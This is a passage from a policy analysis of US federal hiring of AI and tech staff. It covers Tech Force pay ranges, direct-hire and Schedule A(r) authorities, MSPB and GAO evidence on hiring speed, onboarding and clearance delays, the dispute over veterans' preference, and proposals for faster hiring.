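When OPM launched the Tech Force in December 2025, the trade publication MeriTalk reported expected salaries of $150,000 to $200,000. Kupor gave a lower range, about $130,000 to $195,000, according to Federal News Network's *OPM seeks early-career talent for ‘Tech Force’ federal hiring initiative*. He said most recruits would enter at GS-13 or GS-14.

The top of both ranges looks optimistic. No one on the ordinary General Schedule can earn a salary of $200,000, and GS-14 pay in Washington ends at $187,093. OPM's *Mission Engineer*, a Tech Force announcement for weapons-simulation engineers that closes on 22 December 2026, offers $143,913 to $187,093. That is the full GS-14 range in Washington, even though the Department of War uses a different pay scale for the job. Recruits may also qualify for bonuses under the department's policy.

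These are still high salaries for a programme aimed at people early in their careers. GS-9, the typical grade for a new recruit with a master's degree, starts at about half as much. The Tech Force achieves most of the increase by hiring at a high grade, before adding any incentives. For the engineer in the example, the fellowship at GS-14 step 1 would pay $22,128 a year more than the permanent job at GS-13 step 1, but would last at most four years.

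FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026) reported that about 500 Tech Force engineers were working for agencies by mid-November 2026, against an initial goal of 1,000. Officials also complained of lengthy onboarding and difficulties with veterans' preference, so the shortfall should not be blamed on pay. Still, several hundred engineers were willing to work at these rates.

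### Can the government compete?

Federal pay offers cannot compete at the top of the market, and OPM's director, Kupor (2026), more or less admitted this in *Critical Pay, Critical Talent, and Critical Minerals*. He wrote that even $253,100 had not kept pace with private pay for certain exceptional skills. That is the most a General Schedule employee can receive in a year from salary and incentives combined. A $300,000 cash offer from an AI company to an engineer therefore beats any offer an agency can make without special approval, even before counting the shares that such companies often add.

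At lower pay levels, the tools would arguably be enough if agencies used them. The gap between the standard and the best GS-13 offer is large, and agencies have not used most of the waivers and critical position pay available to them. Kupor blames unnecessary regulations for the low use of critical pay. OPM also argues that pay is often not the main reason employees give for being satisfied or wanting to stay. This evidence is limited because those employees had already accepted federal pay, and engineers who turned the government down might answer differently.

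The best reply to this case is that a pay authority lets an agency spend more without giving it more money. OPM acknowledged in the 2025 rule that budgets may limit the use of incentives, and Ahuja had likewise told managers to design their incentives within the available budget. An organisation that commented on the rule urged agencies to set money aside in advance, warning that they would otherwise lose talent. A manager with a fixed budget may well have to choose between a generous offer to one engineer and ordinary offers to two.

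Because the tools are discretionary, the offer also depends heavily on which agency makes it. One agency asked OPM to limit the larger incentives to agencies with documented critical needs, so that it wouldn't be "competing with everyone as we currently are now". OPM declined, saying each agency knows its own needs best. Another commenter wanted incentives tied to private-sector conditions in each occupation. This would help with AI jobs in particular, but Congress would have to change the law.

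Shares are harder to match because the government has no equity to give. The Tech Force partly gets around this by letting people take leave from a private employer, work for an agency and keep their deferred compensation. This makes a short stint in government much less costly for someone with unvested shares. By early June 2026, however, OPM had brought in only one technologist directly from an industry partner. Conflict-of-interest rules could also keep such recruits off some of the AI projects they know best.

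It is hard to establish how often agencies offer incentives to AI staff. Congress required OPM to report on agencies' use of recruitment, relocation and retention incentives only for 2005 to 2009, and in December 2025 OPM said it had no current plans to publish more reports. OPM collects data on each incentive but not on the length of the service agreements, so outsiders cannot tell whether agencies are using the incentives well or barely using them.

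Base salaries may soon fall further behind. They rose by 1 per cent in 2026, and in August Trump proposed freezing them for most federal employees in 2027. He claimed this would not harm recruitment or retention (Wagner, 2026, *Trump formally proposes pay freeze for most federal workers*), but unions predicted that it would (Wagner, 2026, *Trump’s 2027 pay freeze has unions warning of recruitment, retention problems*). In late November, dozens of unions were asking Congress to override the freeze and grant a raise of at least 3.8 per cent (Federal News Network, 2026, *Unions urge Congress to reject Trump’s federal pay freeze*). A freeze would also hold down the incentives, because their limits are percentages of basic pay.

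## Whether the authorities made hiring faster

Filling a federal vacancy takes many steps, and each hiring authority shortens only some of them. Under GW-009, an agency does not have to rank applicants or apply veterans' preference. The US Tech Force saves time on advertising and testing.

| Stage | AI direct hire (GW-009) | Schedule A(r), as the Tech Force uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Writing and classifying the job | Agency does it | Agency matches its vacancy to one of OPM's standard jobs |
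| Advertising and testing | Agency does it | OPM does it once for everyone |
| Ranking and veterans' preference | Removed | Both remain |
| Priority for displaced federal staff | Remains | Doesn't apply |
| Confirming the funds | Agency does it | Agency does it |
| Vetting, security clearance and onboarding | Agency does it | Agency does it |

The stages that neither route shortens can take the longest. LawAI's *US Tech Force*, an analysis from early 2026, puts ordinary competitive hiring at about 100 days and a typical new employee's security clearance at two to six months or more. Not every AI job needs a clearance, but for those that do, an agency could still wait months for an engineer to start after choosing her quickly.

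In *Current OPM Cross-Government Hiring Actions*, OPM's director, Kupor (2026), told agencies to remove the barriers that delayed their selections from OPM's candidate lists. Direct hire does not remove the barriers he named, which were the availability of interview panels, questions about job classification, confirmation of funds, the start of security checks and the capacity to onboard people.

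### Evidence from before the AI authority

The Merit Systems Protection Board (MSPB), an independent agency that hears federal employees' appeals and studies the civil service, published *Direct-Hire Authority Under 5 U.S.C. § 3304* in 2021, almost three years before OPM issued GW-009 under the same statute. MSPB analysed workforce data, mainly for fiscal years 2014 to 2018, and held focus groups and interviews with personnel staff. In 2019 it sent a questionnaire to agencies' personnel chiefs, and 19 agencies replied.

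Agencies made almost 7,000 appointments under these authorities in 2018, but these had accounted for an average of only about 6 per cent of competitive-service hires since 2012. Most of the appointments were medical. Direct hire accounted for 86 per cent of competitive-service hires in nursing and 22 per cent in information technology, so the data are more useful for assessing hospital hiring than software hiring.

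Fourteen of the 19 personnel chiefs said direct hire had made hiring more timely. The focus groups suggested that this was because an agency can make a tentative offer as soon as it establishes that an applicant is qualified. But MSPB did not report how many days this saved, and the chiefs were judging a process their own offices ran. MSPB also warned that some chiefs may have had other kinds of direct hire in mind, such as those Congress gave the Department of Defense. Eight chiefs said security clearance delays were at least a slight hindrance, and six said the same of the length of the process even with direct hire.

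More chiefs, 15 of the 19, said direct hire had improved the quality of new employees. This is surprising because agencies using direct hire aren't supposed to rank qualified candidates. MSPB found signs that agencies were comparing candidates anyway. Seventeen used structured interviews, and 18 valued being able to hire people they had recruited. MSPB concluded that agencies were satisfied at least partly because they got better candidates, more than because they got an adequate one sooner.

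The workforce data neither confirm nor contradict the chiefs' view of quality. Some focus-group participants had noticed higher turnover among direct hires, but this pattern disappeared when MSPB compared people in the same occupation. Within an occupation, direct hires left at about the same rate over three years as people who entered by other competitive-service routes.

Participants also worried about fairness. A couple said managers could use direct hire to "get around" veterans' preference, and others thought internal candidates might get less consideration. Women, however, made up 28 per cent of direct hires in information technology, against 20 per cent of those hired through other competitive-service routes. Racial and ethnic diversity among direct hires was at least comparable.

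Veterans made up 22 per cent of direct hires and 50 per cent of other competitive-service hires. MSPB cautioned that part of this gap reflects the kinds of jobs involved, since agencies rarely use direct hire for the clerical and manual jobs that many veterans enter. Its breakdown by job category shows how the hired veterans were distributed across categories, but not what share of each category's hires they made up. By a rough calculation from MSPB's figures, veterans were about 22 per cent of direct hires and about 44 per cent of other hires in professional and administrative jobs combined. The large number of nurses may account for some of the difference, but the concern about veterans looks better founded than MSPB's cautious wording implies.

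### The first year of AI hiring

OPM announced in November 2024 that the AI Talent Surge had brought more than 250 AI practitioners into government over the previous year. It did not break the total down by hiring authority, so the figure could include people who came through GW-009, a fellowship, ordinary competition or the older science and engineering authority.

A split would help, but it still wouldn't show how many of those people the government would not have hired without direct hire. Agencies would have recruited some AI staff in 2024 anyway, and they also had help from White House attention, job fairs and a joint recruitment of data scientists. To isolate the effect, OPM would need to compare similar vacancies with and without direct hire. It could compare computer scientists at GS-7 and GS-9, because GW-009 covers GS-9 but not GS-7. The authority codes on the SF-50 give OPM the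 basic data for such a study.

GAO's 2016 report *Federal Hiring* found that agencies had used 105 hiring authorities in fiscal year 2014 but had relied on 20 of them for 91 per cent of new appointments. OPM officials didn't know whether agencies found the others less effective or weren't familiar with them. OPM already tracked time to hire and surveyed managers and applicants, but neither it nor the agencies used the results to work out which authorities were effective. GAO recommended that OPM do this analysis and then expand, merge or abolish authorities accordingly.

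In March 2024, OPM cited its new AI authorities to GAO as progress on this recommendation. GAO replied, in effect, that adding authorities addressed only part of it and that OPM still had to analyse how well they worked. OPM had provided no update by March 2025. That August, GAO (2025) still listed making hiring authorities more effective among its priorities for OPM.

MSPB assessed the AI measures themselves in its *Annual Report for FY 2024* (June 2025). It praised direct hire for streamlining recruitment and the pay memo for putting the available tools in one place. It gave no hiring data to support this, so the praise is for the design of the measures. OPM told MSPB that it planned to judge success by selection rates, hiring managers' satisfaction and the number of job announcements with competency-based assessments. MSPB said these data would need time to mature. They could show whether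 agencies were finding suitable people, but not whether they were hiring faster.

### The Tech Force in 2026

The Tech Force is a later test of Schedule A(r), with more detailed figures. OPM hoped to reach its goal of 1,000 people as early as the end of March 2026.

| Date | Progress |
|---|---|
| 15 December 2025 | OPM announces the programme |
| 2 February 2026 | The first applications close |
| March | OPM releases its first two candidate lists |
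| Mid-April | Three lists hold just over 700 names |
| Early May | The first fellow starts work, at OPM itself |
| Late May | About 200 hired, 10 of them at work |
| June | About 60 at work |
| Mid-November | About 500 at work |

Federal News Network's *OPM releases first round of Tech Force candidates* (2026) reported the first lists, and FedScoop gave their sizes. OPM had screened several hundred people within about ten weeks of the closing date, which is respectable for a new programme, but bringing them on board was slower. The first fellow began about three months after applications closed, and four months after that date only 60 or so had started. LawAI's 100-day average may use different start and end points, but these dates don't suggest that the first cohort was hired faster than ordinary recruits.

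A shortage of candidates doesn't explain the delay. In early June, Kupor told agencies that 911 vetted Tech Force candidates were available, among 3,529 people on OPM's lists. FedScoop's *Tech Force director says roughly 200 have been hired through the program* (2026) reported that Eric Sidle, the housing department's chief information officer, would have liked to hire 50 to 100 of them. His department had been overhauling its hiring process and was only then starting background checks on the people it had chosen.

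Kupor gave a further explanation in Nextgov/FCW's *Tech Force set out to hire 1,000 technologists last year* (2026), calling federal hiring a "heavyweight process" and saying OPM had needed to clear up confusion among agencies' personnel staff about which rules applied. For instance, some had been unsure whether the priority for displaced federal employees covered Tech Force jobs (it does not). Agencies were also unused to hiring from a central list.

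Onboarding could add to the delay. Dawn Zimmer, chief information officer at the Department of Energy, said that even if the Tech Force brought her 300 people, her personnel office might take a month to onboard them, according to FedScoop's *OPM wants to leverage talent exchanges that would place feds in industry*.

Recruits outside the Tech Force were waiting too. In June 2026 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) expected to make about 180 tentative offers by the end of the month, MeriTalk reported. On 9 September about 250 people with tentative offers were still awaiting clearance and had no start date (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*). Some of them had probably been waiting for more than two months. CISA's choice of hiring authority could not have shortened that wait.

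OPM denies that the Tech Force is failing. Kupor said in November that it was "going really well", and a spokesperson told FedScoop that OPM was hiring on a rolling basis and would reach its goal. The growth from 10 people at work to 500 in under six months partly supports this, and suggests that some of the early delay came from setting up a new system. However, FedScoop reported in May that the government had lost more than 16,500 people in information technology roles since Trump took office, so 500 fellows would replace only about 3 per cent of them.

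The Tech Force isn't a clean test of Schedule A(r) either, because agencies had lost many personnel staff in the 2025 cuts, which would probably have slowed any hiring route. Opinions also differ on the quality of the candidates. Sidle found them impressive and praised the screening, but a person familiar with the programme told Nextgov/FCW that they lacked the experience typical of GS-14 employees.

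### The dispute over veterans' preference

In July 2026 Pete Waterman, who runs FedRAMP, the government's security programme for cloud services, complained on LinkedIn that veterans' preference was keeping qualified technologists out. He wrote that the Tech Force had not let his team consider non-veterans until it had made offers to all the veterans. He also apologised to people who had applied directly to FedRAMP. According to FedScoop's *FedRAMP director put on admin leave after veterans' hiring preference comments*, he said his personnel office had decided to review only the veterans among them.

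The General Services Administration put Waterman on leave and said it had "zero tolerance" for comments that disparaged veterans. He returned to work on 27 August, MeriTalk reported. In Nextgov/FCW's *GSA official says veterans' preference in federal hiring is hampering tech recruiting* (2026), a chief executive who is a veteran responded that many qualified veterans could do the job, and a Treasury recruiter wanted better training for personnel staff instead of complaints about the law.

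In the same article, Jenny Mattingley of the Partnership for Public Service, a non-profit that works on government reform, suggested a compromise in which agencies test everyone's skills first and apply the preference only to those who pass. She had led a programme that did this when she worked at OMB. Testing first ensures that the veterans at the top of the list can do the work, and it probably would have helped FedRAMP's recruitment.

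Testing candidates before applying veterans' preference would not have resolved Waterman's complaint about the Tech Force. The Tech Force already does this, and his team still had to go through the veterans first. A manager can't easily use either Schedule A or direct hire to hire the best candidate regardless of veteran status. FedScoop's *Cash out veterans' preference in federal hiring, honor their debt*, an opinion piece, proposes paying veterans compensation in place of the preference. This would remove the conflict but would require an act of Congress.

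### Proposals for faster hiring

According to MSPB, the Partnership for Public Service and the Volcker Alliance proposed in 2018 that agencies be allowed to use direct hire without OPM's approval, and that a shortage of "highly qualified" candidates be enough to justify it. Congress had already given the Department of Veterans Affairs the looser "highly qualified" standard. The change would suit agencies, which seem to want direct hire largely to hire better people. The argument that it would speed up hiring is weaker, because agencies already have government-wide direct-hire authority for many AI jobs, and the worst delays of 2026 came after candidates had cleared the screening.

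The main objection to direct hire is that it undermines hiring on merit. By law, agencies are supposed to select people on their relative ability, which direct hire doesn't require. Direct hire of all kinds grew from an average of 4 per cent of competitive-service hires in 2003–08 to 27 per cent in 2018, and MSPB feared that it could displace competitive hiring without anyone planning it. The retention figures suggest that direct hire hasn't lowered quality, at least in the jobs MSPB studied. The figures on veterans are more troubling, because an agency that widened direct hire might recruit fewer of them.

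A second proposal is to keep competition but share the work, through better tests and common lists of candidates. OPM has adopted much of this, and Newhouse (2026) pointed out in *After year of pushing employees out, OPM embraces familiar recruiting playbook* that the Biden administration had used the same methods. Pooled recruitment helped OPM and seven agencies hire about 5,000 people during the Biden-era infrastructure drive. But a former OMB official wrote for the Federation of American Scientists in spring 2026 that the lists often went to waste. Agencies distrusted tests they hadn't run and screened people again. Many hiring managers never heard that a list existed, and some candidates' eligibility ran out before they received an offer.

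The official thought the problem was that agencies share the list and then do everything else separately. The remedy would be to pool the later stages too, with joint interview days, offers within 48 hours and a prompt in the hiring software whenever a suitable list exists. Agencies would also have to commit funded jobs before OPM started recruiting. The Tech Force's record fits this explanation well, since OPM produced hundreds of names quickly and agencies then took months to hire a fraction of them. In the June memo, Kupor told agencies to check the lists before advertising, put a senior person in charge and record how long they took to fill jobs. The former official would probably doubt that this is enough, having seen earlier administrations respond to the same complaints with more guidance.

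LawAI focused on the stages after selection. It recommended interim clearances, which let a recruit start work during the full investigation if the first review raises no concerns. These can save months, but agencies use them unevenly, perhaps because they overestimate the risk that the clearance will ultimately be denied. This proposal addresses the delay at CISA more directly than any change to ranking could. It would not help recruits who don't need a clearance or those held up by a slow personnel office.

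LawAI also wanted Congress to fund the Tech Force directly, because each agency has to find the money for its own fellows. An earlier scheme, the Presidential Management Fellows, shows the risk of making agencies pay. OPM chose the finalists and charged agencies $8,000 per hire, and over the programme's last ten years about half of the finalists never got a federal job. Long hiring times probably contributed too. Kupor's list of barriers also includes confirming funds, so dedicated funding is one of the better-supported ideas.

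All of these proposals depend on personnel offices that can carry them out. Mattingley told Nextgov/FCW that changing the law would matter little unless agencies rebuilt those offices, because their staff decide how to apply the law. The Tech Force's experience supports her view. Its hiring authority was available from the first day, but agencies' personnel staff still had to learn how to use it.
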